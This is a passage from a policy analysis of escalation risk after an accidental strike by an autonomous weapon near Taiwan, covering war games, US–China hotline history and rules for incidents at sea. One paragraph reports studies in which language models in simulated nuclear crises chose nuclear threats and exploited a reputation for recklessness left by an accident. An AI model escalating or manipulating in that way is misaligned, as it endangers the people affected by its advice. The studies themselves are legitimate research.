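Lin-Greenberg's war games compared responses to the downing of a drone and of a crewed aircraft. He recruited 28 people with US military experience, randomly assigned them to seven teams, and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response. In the scenario, a fictional country, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

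None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike, but all three that lost a crewed aircraft did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance that the three teams favouring strikes would be exactly the three that had lost a crew is 1 in 35. Because there were only seven teams, Lin-Greenberg relies more on what the players said. Those who had lost a drone joked about it, and one asked, "Where do you bury the survivors?" An Army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off."

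The drone teams still worried about looking weak, and proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and displays of air power. Teams in both groups mostly discussed how to prevent the next attack, and anger seems to have played a smaller part.

A separate survey of 158 American officers supported the result. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike, and on average picked milder ones when the aircraft was a drone. This was true even when the pilot of the crewed aircraft had been rescued, so pilot deaths alone do not explain the difference.

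These findings could easily make autonomous weapons seem safer than they are. The players were responding to the loss of a machine, whereas in a malfunction like the one in the strait, a machine would kill people. By Lin-Greenberg's reasoning, escalation would then be more likely, because the deaths of nine sailors would provoke anger and demands for action that the loss of an empty drone does not. His players were also American officers dealing with an imaginary country, and elected leaders might care more about public opinion.

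Restraint after losing drones may also encourage more confrontations. According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg shares Sacks's worry about moral hazard, in which leaders take more risks when fewer of their own people are in danger. In another of his war games, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones because they expected little retaliation. He argues in his 2025 book that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", according to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. The overall risk depends on the number of confrontations and the chance that each one escalates. If drones tripled the first and halved the second, the risk would rise by half.

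#### An AI weapon that kills by mistake

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the imagined sinking, reported in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They divided 214 people with backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence or academia into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a crisis set in 2026, in which an American aircraft carrier and its escorts faced many Chinese maritime militia boats (civilian-looking vessels that work with the armed forces) near the Taiwan Strait.

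In the first round, teams recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the weapon as having higher or lower accuracy and its crew as well or poorly trained. In the second round's scenario, the president had used the weapon whatever the teams had advised, and it had misfired, killing or wounding some of the militia. The teams then planned for a China that wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo, which the researchers also chose at random.

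China's posture had a statistically significant effect on the teams' recommendations, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. Experts apparently paid more attention to what China seemed to want than to the technical details. If Chinese leaders reason the same way, an American explanation of the software failure may matter less to them than what the American fleet does next.

The evidence that China's posture affected the teams' choices is stronger than the evidence that accuracy and training had no effect. With about 24 teams on each side of a comparison, the difference in how often they chose an action would have to be around 28 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance, so a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed.

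The players also advised the United States, which had fired the weapon. They knew the misfire was a mistake because the researchers had told them, and the president had instructed them to protect American lives and the fleet first, then to avoid an escalating crisis. A team advising China would have known only that an American weapon had hit Chinese boats. An experiment with teams playing China could vary whether the strike was caused by a fault, an unauthorised act or an order, show every team the same evidence, and record what they concluded.

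#### Language models in simulated crises

Language models can play far more crisis games than people can, though their choices may not resemble those of real leaders. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play 21 nuclear crises against each other or copies of themselves. The program occasionally replaced a model's move with a more violent one, and only the model whose move it was knew that this was an accident. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the matches, and some models tried to exploit the reputation for recklessness that an accident had given them. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because an accident had intensified an already extreme choice. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios in many versions. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear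 use in between 8 and 23 percent of its answers. But when the researchers repeated each question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. The design of a game may matter as much as the model. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, report that in their few runs the models found ways out of the crisis until one side had orders to settle the dispute on its own terms. These results reveal little about weapons, since software that recognises boats does not weigh nuclear threats. They matter more for AI systems that might help a government interpret a sinking, and the low agreement between repeated answers is a good reason not to act on a single one.

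### Lost drones that did not start a war

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone worth about $130 million. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) notes that the incident had many of the conditions for a wider war, because the drone was expensive and well known and tensions had been rising since the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran. President Donald Trump said that a crew on board "would have made a big, big difference". The United States responded with a cyberattack.

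The United States came closer to launching airstrikes than that outcome suggests. Trump said the next day that he had called off strikes on three sites ten minutes before they were due, after hearing that they might kill 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of a drone. The case supports Lin-Greenberg's theory, but the restraint depended on one person's late decision.

On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then struck it, and the drone was lost. Shugart points out that flying the same way near a crewed plane would have broken Washington and Moscow's agreement on incidents at sea. American officials accused the Russian pilots of flying recklessly but said at first that they did not know whether the collision was intentional. The United States protested, published the drone's video and kept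 flying over the area. Washington could leave the question of intent open without much danger because nobody had died and no further attack followed.

Two incidents in 2015 come close to a natural experiment in how a state reacts to losing a drone rather than a crewed aircraft. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Moscow publicly ignored the incident. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two countries and their quarrel were the same in both cases, but the comparison is imperfect because the drone was much less valuable and its loss was easier to ignore.

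In all of these cases the drone's owner was the victim, and none of the drones had chosen a target. A better guide to the imagined sinking is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia. The bombing killed three Chinese journalists. The United States apologised and said it had picked the wrong building because of faulty maps. The Chinese government did not accept this explanation, and protesters attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, but the government did not retaliate with force.

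That crisis shows that two countries can avoid fighting even when one doesn't believe the other's apology. But the bombs fell thousands of kilometres from China, which then had a much weaker navy and no good way to retaliate. Neither country had to worry that the other was about to sink its fleet, as both would in the Taiwan Strait today.

### Chinese views on controlling a crisis

Chinese military writers have traditionally been fairly confident that they can manage a crisis and gain from it. Bresnick (2024), in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, describes official guidance from 2013 under which measured escalation can help achieve political goals. Chinese theorists also write about seizing the opportunities that crises create. The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, an official text, emphasizes what Chinese strategists call "war situation control", or steering the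 course and intensity of a conflict. This confidence applies mainly to conventional fighting. Chinese strategists have been less sure that anyone could control a nuclear exchange, and in recent years they have become more cautious about control in general.

Work on AI is more pessimistic. Bresnick reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future warfare, mostly by people connected with the armed forces or the defence industry. Almost every article that discussed escalation argued that AI would make it harder to control. Scholars at the National University of Defense Technology wrote that large-scale military use of AI would make the outbreak of crises more uncertain and harder to control. Other scholars worried that armed forces would field AI weapons before testing them properly, that autonomous weapons could push both sides towards "infinite escalation", and that automated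 cyber defences could spread a conflict.

Some Chinese scholars also link accidents to nuclear war. They fear that systems nobody can fully explain might behave unexpectedly and make nuclear command and communications less reliable. American analysts have much the same concerns, so the two countries disagree less in the academic literature than in official policy.

The difference from older doctrine matters because a plan to profit from a crisis assumes that each step will have roughly the intended effect. A commander can order a patrol to pass close to an American ship, judge the reaction and stop. If the patrol consists of autonomous boats, one of them may fire without an order and send a signal that nobody intended.

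Academic articles do not set policy, however, and Bresnick found no sign that Beijing would soon change its official approach. The articles may also overstate Chinese officers' private concerns, since scholars who follow the English-language debate could be repeating some of its arguments. But they do show that officers and engineers inside the Chinese system can argue for caution in print.

The older doctrine could also make it harder for Washington to believe that a Chinese accident was unintended. Suppose a Chinese drone hit an American destroyer and Beijing blamed a malfunction. American analysts who had read that China uses measured escalation to gain an advantage might suspect a deliberate test of American resolve, even if Beijing was telling the truth.

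### How much the historical record can reassure

Shugart, who worries about this rivalry more than most, accepts that accidents and misunderstandings have seldom led to open war. Even after an accident damages a ship or kills a crew, leaders must still decide to fight, and they usually have time to choose something else. In 1969, North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed 31 people. The United States mobilised a large force, but no war followed.

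The record of nuclear-armed rivals is also reassuring. The United States and the Soviet Union went through more than four decades of collisions, shoot-downs and false alarms without going to war with each other. Leaders on both sides knew that a war could destroy their countries, as American and Chinese leaders do now.

The absence of war after past incidents is limited evidence that future ones will end safely, just as a clean test record is limited evidence that a weapon is safe. Suppose historians found 60 dangerous incidents between nuclear-armed rivals, none of which led to war. By the Rule of Three, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 5 percent of such incidents lead to war. A 5 percent chance of war per incident would be a high risk if large drone fleets produced several serious incidents a year. The calculation also assumes that future incidents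 will resemble past ones, nearly all of which involved human crews.

Shugart gives several reasons why the US–China rivalry may be more dangerous than the record suggests. The two governments disagree about who has the right to operate where the incidents happen, their forces have strong reasons to fire first, and AI may speed up decisions. They have also lacked the kind of regularly used military links that helped Washington and Moscow during the Cold War.

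Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Disputed waters and dangerous missiles were also present in the Cold War, when American and Soviet ships followed each other within missile range, but the two superpowers had no dispute at sea quite like the one over Taiwan, which Beijing regards as part of its own territory. Faster decisions are a concern mainly if leaders let software hurry them. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* argues that psychology and the behaviour of organisations will shape how people use AI, and its effect on nuclear risk, more than the technology will.

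Uncrewed forces might make a crisis safer, as long as they hit only other machines. Shugart suggests that governments could use them as a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, pressuring a rival and accepting the loss of some machines without killing anyone. A weapon that mistook a crewed cutter for a drone boat and attacked it would cause the casualties this approach is meant to avoid.

The timing of a malfunction would probably matter more than anything in the software. In a quiet month, the sinking of a cutter might end in protests, compensation and a long dispute over drone patrols. During a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, Beijing might take the same missile for the first shot of an American attack. Malfunctions would also be more likely then, because both navies would have more boats at sea, face more jamming and have more reason to let the boats fire without human approval.

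## What a crisis channel does, and how US–China military channels have performed

After the imagined sinking in the Taiwan Strait, the US Navy would hold most of the evidence that its boat had fired by mistake. Chinese leaders would need that evidence before deciding how to respond, and a crisis channel exists to get it to them. A working phone line solves only a small part of this problem.

### From the missile to the phone call

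The boat fires at two in the morning, which is early afternoon of the previous day in Washington. The Americans first have to notice that something has gone wrong, which takes half an hour in this example. If the boat's link works, it reports that it has attacked an enemy missile boat, which looks like a success to a supervisor. If jamming has cut the link, the Americans may learn of the attack from the cutter's distress call.

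Next they have to confirm what happened. They can find out whether anyone ordered the shot by checking the command log and asking the few officers who had the authority, which might take an hour. Finding out why the boat fired could take days, or be impossible if the boat has sunk. The first message therefore has to go out before anyone knows the cause, and guessing would be a mistake. If Washington blamed a sensor on Monday and a software update on Tuesday, Chinese analysts would have good reason to doubt both explanations.

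The slowest step is usually finding someone with permission to speak. An American captain could radio nearby Chinese ships at once, but the White House would probably want to approve any admission that an American missile had killed nine people. The wait could be much longer in China. According to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. Lower-level officials who spoke to a foreign government on their own could face accusations of foreign influence.

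The main military line between the two countries is the Defense Telephone Link, an encrypted connection between their defence ministries. The Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015) sets out a voluntary procedure for using it. In normal times the caller should give 48 hours' notice, but a crisis call needs none. The request must be in writing and give the caller, the person who should take the call, the reason and a preferred time. The other side should accept or refuse in writing within 24 hours, and the rules set no shorter limit for a crisis. Either side may propose a deputy if the right person is unavailable.

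Authentication, or proving who is calling, takes little time on an encrypted line but becomes harder if that line fails. The 2015 rules suggest considering non-secure communications in that case. However, software can now imitate a defence secretary's voice, so a careful duty officer would hang up and call back on a known number.

Translation takes minutes if interpreters are on duty, but a mistranslation could be serious. "We have lost control of the boat" might mean that the boat is drifting harmlessly, that it is still choosing targets, or that someone else has captured it.

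Even if Chinese leaders believe the message, they still have to order ships, aircraft and missile units to hold fire, and the person on the phone may not have the power to do that. In 2024 China's defence minister, Dong Jun, was not a member of the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces. China Brief's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* describes the defence minister's post as largely diplomatic. An American defence secretary who reached the minister would still have to wait for someone else to decide.

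Suppose Washington spends another hour on the wording and is ready to call at 4:30 a.m. If Beijing then takes 12 hours to answer, as its foreign ministry reportedly did in a crisis in 2001, the conversation starts at 4:30 p.m. Almost all the delay comes from people deciding what to say and whether to talk.

### What the message has to contain

A useful first message would be short. It would give the time and place of the launch, and state that an American boat had fired without orders and that the navy did not yet know why. It would list the other boats with the same software, their positions and the orders the navy had just sent them. It would warn of anything that might look like a second attack, such as an American rescue ship heading for the cutter. It would give the time of the next message, so that nobody in Beijing had to interpret the silence before it.

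If two of the other boats had stopped responding, Washington would also have to say so in the message and give their last known positions. This would be the hardest part to send, because it would tell a rival where to find American weapons that nobody can command. Chinese captains would need the positions more than anything else in the message, to keep clear of both boats. A second missile would also make the claim of an accident much harder to believe.

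### Why an explanation alone persuades so little

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in the light of new evidence, shows how much a call could achieve. All the figures here are invented. Suppose Chinese analysts start with a 30 percent belief that the missile was an accident and a 70 percent belief that it was an attack. After a real accident, Washington would call to explain 90 percent of the time. An attacker might make the same call to gain time, and the analysts think this would happen after half of all attacks. Their belief in an accident after the call is then

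(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.27 / 0.62, or about 44 percent.

Suppose the caller provides evidence that an attacker would fake only 5 percent of the time. The 0.5 becomes 0.05, and the belief rises to 0.27 / 0.305, or about 89 percent.

| What Beijing receives | Chance after an accident | Chance after an attack | Resulting belief in an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| No call | 10% | 50% | 8% |
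| A call with an explanation | 90% | 50% | 44% |
| A call with evidence that is hard to fake | 90% | 5% | 89% |

A leader who would strike back if an attack seemed more likely than an accident would still strike after the bare explanation, because the chance of an attack would be 56 percent. Adding the evidence lowers that chance to 11 percent. Silence is worse than a bare explanation, since it lowers the chance of an accident from 30 percent to 8 percent. Silence has this effect only if Beijing is taking calls, because if it is refusing them, it can't conclude anything from not having heard an explanation.

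The result depends heavily on what the analysts believed at the start. In a quiet month, they might begin at 80 percent, and the explanation alone would raise their belief to 88 percent. Starting from 30 percent, they would need the hard evidence to reach about the same level.

Sensor records sent over the line would be fairly weak evidence, because a navy planning an attack could prepare false ones. The boats' behavior would be more convincing. If every American boat in the strait stopped, switched off its weapons radar and turned away, the Chinese navy could see this for itself, and an attacker who did the same would give up much of the advantage of surprise. Washington could also tell the Chinese navy that it was free to sink any boat that had stopped responding. Letting Chinese engineers examine the boat that fired would be even stronger evidence, but few navies would give a rival their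 targeting software.

Such steps are risky even for an honest government, because they leave its fleet exposed to retaliation. Suppose Washington were willing to take them after only 40 percent of accidents. Seeing them would still raise Beijing's estimate of the probability of an accident to 77 percent. Not seeing them would lower it to 21 percent, even though Washington would not take them after 60 percent of real accidents.

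Americans have the same worry about Chinese calls. The Washington Times (2020) reported fears among foreign-policy specialists and military and intelligence officials that new crisis lines with China could become tools of attack or deception. This is a reason to treat a call as weak evidence, but not to refuse it, because officials can listen to an explanation without believing it.

### The line between Washington and Moscow

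The usual model for a crisis channel is the link the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963. During the Cuban Missile Crisis the year before, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive, and Khrushchev had one broadcast on Radio Moscow to save time. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) traces the link to an American working paper of December 1962 about the danger of war through accident, miscalculation or failed communication.

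The link carried text. Two teleprinters exchanged written messages, which gave each side time to read carefully and consider its reply.

On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, and President Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards it. Egypt, a Soviet partner, was losing the war, so Moscow could have mistaken the flight for American intervention. Johnson used the link to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that Israel had apparently hit the ship in error and that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Kosygin passed the message to Egypt. Like the message about the drone boat, Johnson's had to explain a military movement before the other side misread it. His task was easier, though, because Americans were the victims.

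Freeman and McFarland report that Washington and Moscow later used the link dozens of times, and they quote the US defense secretary calling it "invaluable in major crises" in 1983. That is a user's opinion, and nobody can say how those crises would have ended without the link. Neither side is known to have used it during Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that some Soviet officials feared was cover for a real attack.

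### Calls to Beijing, 1999–2023

At a press conference with President Jiang Zemin in 1997, President Clinton said a direct line to Beijing would "make it easier to confer at a moment's notice". The two governments announced the line in April 1998. A year later, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, Jiang refused to take Clinton's call for several days.

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese J-8 fighter over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, where China held its crew of 24 for 11 days. Accounts differ on how long American calls went unanswered during what an American diplomat in Beijing called "the day of phone calls not returned". Freeman and McFarland write that China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the US ambassador.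 Pacific Forum's *Another "hotline" with China isn't the answer* says that 24 hours passed without any answer and that the presidential line went unused.

The crisis ended with an American letter that contained the words "very sorry" twice. Chinese state media reported an apology, while the US government insisted that it had not apologised for the collision. The loose translation was useful because it let each government tell its public what it wanted to hear, but similar looseness would be dangerous in a message about which boats were still armed.

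The United States and China agreed in February 2008 to set up the Defense Telephone Link, a line between their militaries that Washington had sought for years. It failed early, in March 2009, when Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. "No one answered. It just rang," a former Pentagon adviser recalls in Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). The two sides spoke roughly 24 hours later. David Sedney, who negotiated the agreement for the Pentagon, told the magazine that Chinese staff picked up for test calls and holiday greetings, but that when the subject was sensitive, they promised to call back once their leaders were ready, and nothing happened.

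In December 2016 a Chinese ship seized an uncrewed American underwater vehicle. The Chinese crew acknowledged radio messages asking for its return and then ignored them. China gave the vehicle back five days later, apparently without either government using the telephone link. The crews could already talk to each other, so a better line would not have helped.

The clearest success came in the autumn of 2020. Chinese officials feared that President Trump would start a military crisis before the November election. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, used the telephone link to assure his Chinese counterpart that no attack was coming. Freeman and McFarland partly credit unofficial expert dialogues, through which the Pentagon had learned of the Chinese fears. Without them, Milley might not have known about the misunderstanding.

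In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Beijing cut off all military dialogues, according to the Indian news site Firstpost, and neither Milley nor Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin could reach his Chinese counterpart.

Six months later a large Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. Washington called it a spying device, while Beijing said it was a civilian weather balloon. China at first did not answer American diplomats' questions and then shared information slowly, according to a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. An American fighter shot the balloon down on 4 February 2023. Within hours, Austin asked for a call with China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, who declined. His ministry later said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

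The balloon is probably the closest real case to a stray autonomous weapon, although it was unarmed and killed nobody. An uncrewed craft appeared where it alarmed another country, and its owner knew best why it was there. Beijing had several days to explain before anyone fired, whereas the captain of an American destroyer might have only minutes to decide whether to fire on an approaching armed, uncrewed boat.

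### Why Beijing does not answer

Many American officials think Beijing withholds calls as leverage. Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's senior official for Asia, told senators after the balloon incident that China closed and reopened channels to show displeasure or approval. Some Chinese scholars agree. China Brief quotes Wang Xue of Nanjing University as writing that China deliberately refuses and delays calls to show resolve and exert pressure. Wang thinks this helps prevent accidental escalation, because pressure should make the other side back off.

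The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* offers some support for this interpretation. According to Pacific Forum, the text calls communication important in a crisis but heavily emphasizes military coercion. If a show of strength does not make the enemy yield, the text recommends limited combat to stop the crisis from growing. A leader following this advice would want the other side to stay worried for a while, and a friendly phone call would reduce the pressure too soon.

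Beijing gives a different explanation. It objects to American ships and aircraft operating close to China, and it thinks a reliable hotline would make those operations less risky for Washington and therefore more common. In 2021 a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson said Washington "should not claim that it wants to set up a hotline" while increasing its forces in the region (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese senior colonel, told the South China Morning Post that if the United States wanted to avoid accidents, it should stop or reduce its flights near China. Freeman and McFarland liken Chinese leaders' view of hotlines to the idea that seatbelts encourage drivers to speed.

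The two explanations overlap, and both fit the silence after Pelosi's visit. The balloon incident fits the Chinese objection badly, because it happened over the United States and a call could hardly have made American patrols near China safer. Ratner's explanation fits it better, especially as the Chinese ministry itself talked about atmosphere. The 2001 collision fits the Chinese objection well, because it involved the kind of flight Beijing wants to stop.

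The need for permission could also explain much of the record, even without a deliberate strategy. The American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese officials avoid the phone because they fear saying something the Party has not approved. But China has at least six hotlines along its disputed border with India that let battalion and brigade commanders talk immediately. The Party can evidently let junior officers speak when it wants to, though local officers on a mountain border may need less guidance than officers dealing with a dispute over Taiwan.

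China Brief concludes that an unanswered call usually means Chinese leaders see no immediate danger of escalation. Milley's call in 2020 supports this, because Beijing feared an attack and wanted to hear from Washington. If the pattern held, Beijing would be most willing to talk when a call was most needed. That would be encouraging for the drone boat incident, but the inference relies heavily on one successful call. Milley was also reassuring a country that had suffered no harm, while the caller after the sinking would have to explain nine deaths.

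Some Chinese experts favor hotlines. Hu Bo of Peking University has proposed one between the two militaries' regional commands, and another Chinese scholar wants one between the coast guards. Hu also argues that the United States and the Soviet Union could be open with each other because they were roughly equal in strength, while China is weaker than the United States and has more to lose from openness. If Hu is right, China may become more willing to talk as its forces grow stronger.

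### How contacts resumed

The Pentagon reported in 2023 that Beijing had "denied, canceled or ignored" military communications and meetings for much of 2022 and 2023. In November 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to resume high-level military talks. An American official told reporters that the agreement would also allow conversations between regional commanders, according to the Macau Daily Times.

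Regional commanders matter because they control the forces that would be involved in an accident. In September 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads US forces in the Indo-Pacific, held a scheduled call with General Wu Yanan, whose command covers the South China Sea. China Brief found no record of a standing hotline at that level between China and any other country.

The recovery soon had a setback when China's defence minister refused to meet Austin in November 2024, the first such breakdown in a year, according to *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024).

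In early November 2025, after meeting Dong, President Trump's defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the two countries would set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate". Freeman and McFarland called this a longstanding ritual that was unlikely to have any practical effect. By July 2026, Pentagon official Alvaro Smith was telling guests at the Chinese embassy that communication between the militaries was "stronger than it has been in years", Robson (2026) reported. In September, Paparo met in Canada with General Yang Zhibin, whose command covers the Taiwan Strait. It was the first meeting of regional commanders after a two-year freeze.

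The Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, a Pentagon official responsible for China policy, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei led the Chinese side. They discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). In Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026), a Chinese spokesperson said this was the group's fourth meeting and that the two sides had talked about avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation.

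The Pentagon describes the meeting as annual, but the group may have met only four times in six years, if the Chinese count starts with the first meeting of a forerunner in October 2020. Carras and Wang prepare procedures for the people who can order a ship to hold fire, but they can't give that order themselves.

All these contacts, and separate talks on safety at sea, took place while relations between the two presidents were improving. The channels that failed in 2022 and 2023 also worked reasonably well in calmer periods. So although more meetings are good evidence that relations have improved, they are only weak evidence that either side would answer a call after a sinking.

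### The memorandum that remains unsigned

After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese militaries agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the visit also produced an agreement on a channel for AI incidents.

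The militaries had not signed the memorandum by early December, as far as public reports show. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), published on 3 December, describes slow progress and gives no date for a signing. Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of the year within days.

This time much of the delay seems to come from Washington. Sources told the *South China Morning Post* in November that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about what the memorandum should cover. One of them said Beijing seemed keen to finish it, while American officials were divided over how far to cooperate with China, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *防台海擦槍走火？*. This fits Freeman and McFarland's account, in which China readily negotiates channels after a crisis and then leaves them unused in the next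 one, better than the view that Beijing is always the obstacle.

An anonymous Chinese analyst in the same report said that existing mechanisms could handle close encounters between ships or aircraft but not a crisis over Taiwan or one involving nuclear weapons. Another source told the newspaper that the two countries still had no institutionalised system for managing crises at the top level, according to Interfax's *КНР и США разрабатывают соглашение для предотвращения инцидентов между военными*.

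Public reports do not give the memorandum's terms, so it is unclear whether it would apply to autonomous weapons. The two governments could make three changes without revealing their software. The most useful for the drone boat incident would be a reply limit much shorter than 24 hours. Duty officers on both sides could also have standing permission to exchange basic facts, such as the position of a boat that had stopped responding. Agreed translations of phrases like "fired without orders" would save some time and prevent many arguments.

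### The case against relying on a call

In their 2022 Pacific Forum article, Lyle Morris and Kyle Marcrum argue that another hotline would give Washington false hope, because a president who expected Beijing to answer might waste the first hours of a crisis waiting for a reply. They would prefer that Washington speed up its own decisions and settle in advance who speaks for which agency. In the drone boat case, that could cut an hour or more from the time between noticing the attack and sending a message, and it doesn't require China's agreement.

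The Chinese concern that crisis channels encourage risk-taking also deserves some weight. An admiral who believed that a phone call could resolve any accident might send barely tested autonomous boats into the strait sooner. There is no evidence that the existing channels have had this effect, and their record gives little reason for such confidence.

Beijing ignored Washington's calls in the crises of 1999, 2001, 2022 and 2023, and each ended without fighting, so the record does not show that refused calls cause wars. But both sides had days or weeks to calm down in those crises, and there was no armed machine that might fire again while officials decided whether to talk.

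Freeman and McFarland want Washington to keep negotiating channels but to stop assuming they will work in a crisis. They recommend contacts that Beijing would have less reason to suspend, such as quiet, regular meetings between designated officials. The two countries held such talks from the 1950s, when they did not recognise each other diplomatically. Retired generals and admirals from both sides already meet, and they could pass messages when the governments are not speaking. Messages passed this way might help over several days but would be far too slow for the first hour after a missile launch.

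A text link, which the risk researcher Christian Ruhl has proposed, would suit that first hour better. The sender would write a message, and a junior officer at the other end would confirm receipt without replying. This would remove the longest wait in the imagined incident, which is for someone in Beijing to get permission to talk. It would work especially well for a malfunction, because the side whose boat fired has most of the information and mainly needs the other side to read it. Chinese officials would still have to get the message to someone who could act on it, and that person would have to decide whether it was true. That decision would be easier if the two navies had already agreed how an uncrewed boat should behave when its owner has ordered it to stand down.

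## Rules of behaviour for uncrewed ships and aircraft

A navy that loses control of an armed uncrewed boat can explain what happened more easily if both sides already know how such a boat behaves once it has stood down. The boat might stop, switch off its weapons radar and show an agreed pattern of lights. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules of conduct for crewed ships and aircraft in 1972, and most proposals for uncrewed craft start from that agreement.

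### The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s Soviet and American crews regularly harassed each other by bumping ships on purpose, flying low over decks and practising mock attacks. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Two months later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew, while making another close pass of the carrier USS *Essex* (Pedrozo 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). Moscow accepted the invitation in 1970. Naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions to reach an agreement, which Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes to practical discussion away from politics.

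Under the agreement, captains had to follow the international collision rules and stay well clear of the other side's ships, especially those launching aircraft or taking on supplies. Nobody could simulate an attack, launch objects towards a passing ship or shine lights at its bridge. Pilots could not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side had to give advance notice of dangerous activities on the high seas. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to non-military ships. Eleven other NATO countries eventually signed similar agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

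Every year a delegation from one navy visited the other to review the past year's incidents. The two sides handled these quietly, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association. Each navy recorded the other's dangerous manoeuvres, and its attaché raised the serious ones. The American papers for the meeting were stamped for American and Soviet readers only. An American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that a pilot had broken the rules and promising to punish him.

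The reviews continued when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days around USS *Harlan County*, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. A Pentagon lawyer objected that Moscow might call a postponement a breach of the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to complain. The Americans went but skipped the lavish outings, according to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022). Soviet officers came to the United States for the 1981 review.

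Complaints at these meetings changed what crews did. The US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment, "those practices stopped". The US Navy in turn changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers.

In the two years after the agreement took effect, incidents fell from 100 a year to 40, according to Pedrozo, citing an article by a retired American admiral. Relations between the two countries were also improving then, so the agreement was not the only cause. It faced a harder test in the Yom Kippur War of 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides. No serious incident occurred between them. In *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, writes that the agreement reduced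 the risk of accidental conflict only "mildly". Incidents could fall by 60 percent while that risk fell only mildly, because few of them were likely to start a war.

Violations never stopped completely. In 1988 Soviet warships bumped American ships that had entered Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea to assert a right of passage. In February 2017 a Russian attack aircraft flew within 200 yards of USS *Porter* at more than 500 knots, according to a second U.S. Naval Institute article. At that speed it could have reached the ship in less than a second. The U.S. and Russian navies still met that July to review the agreement.

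The same article describes a disagreement that has lasted since the first negotiations. Moscow wanted the agreement to set minimum distances between ships and aircraft, while the US Navy insisted on general rules of good conduct. The text follows the American position and requires ships to remain "well clear" without specifying a distance.

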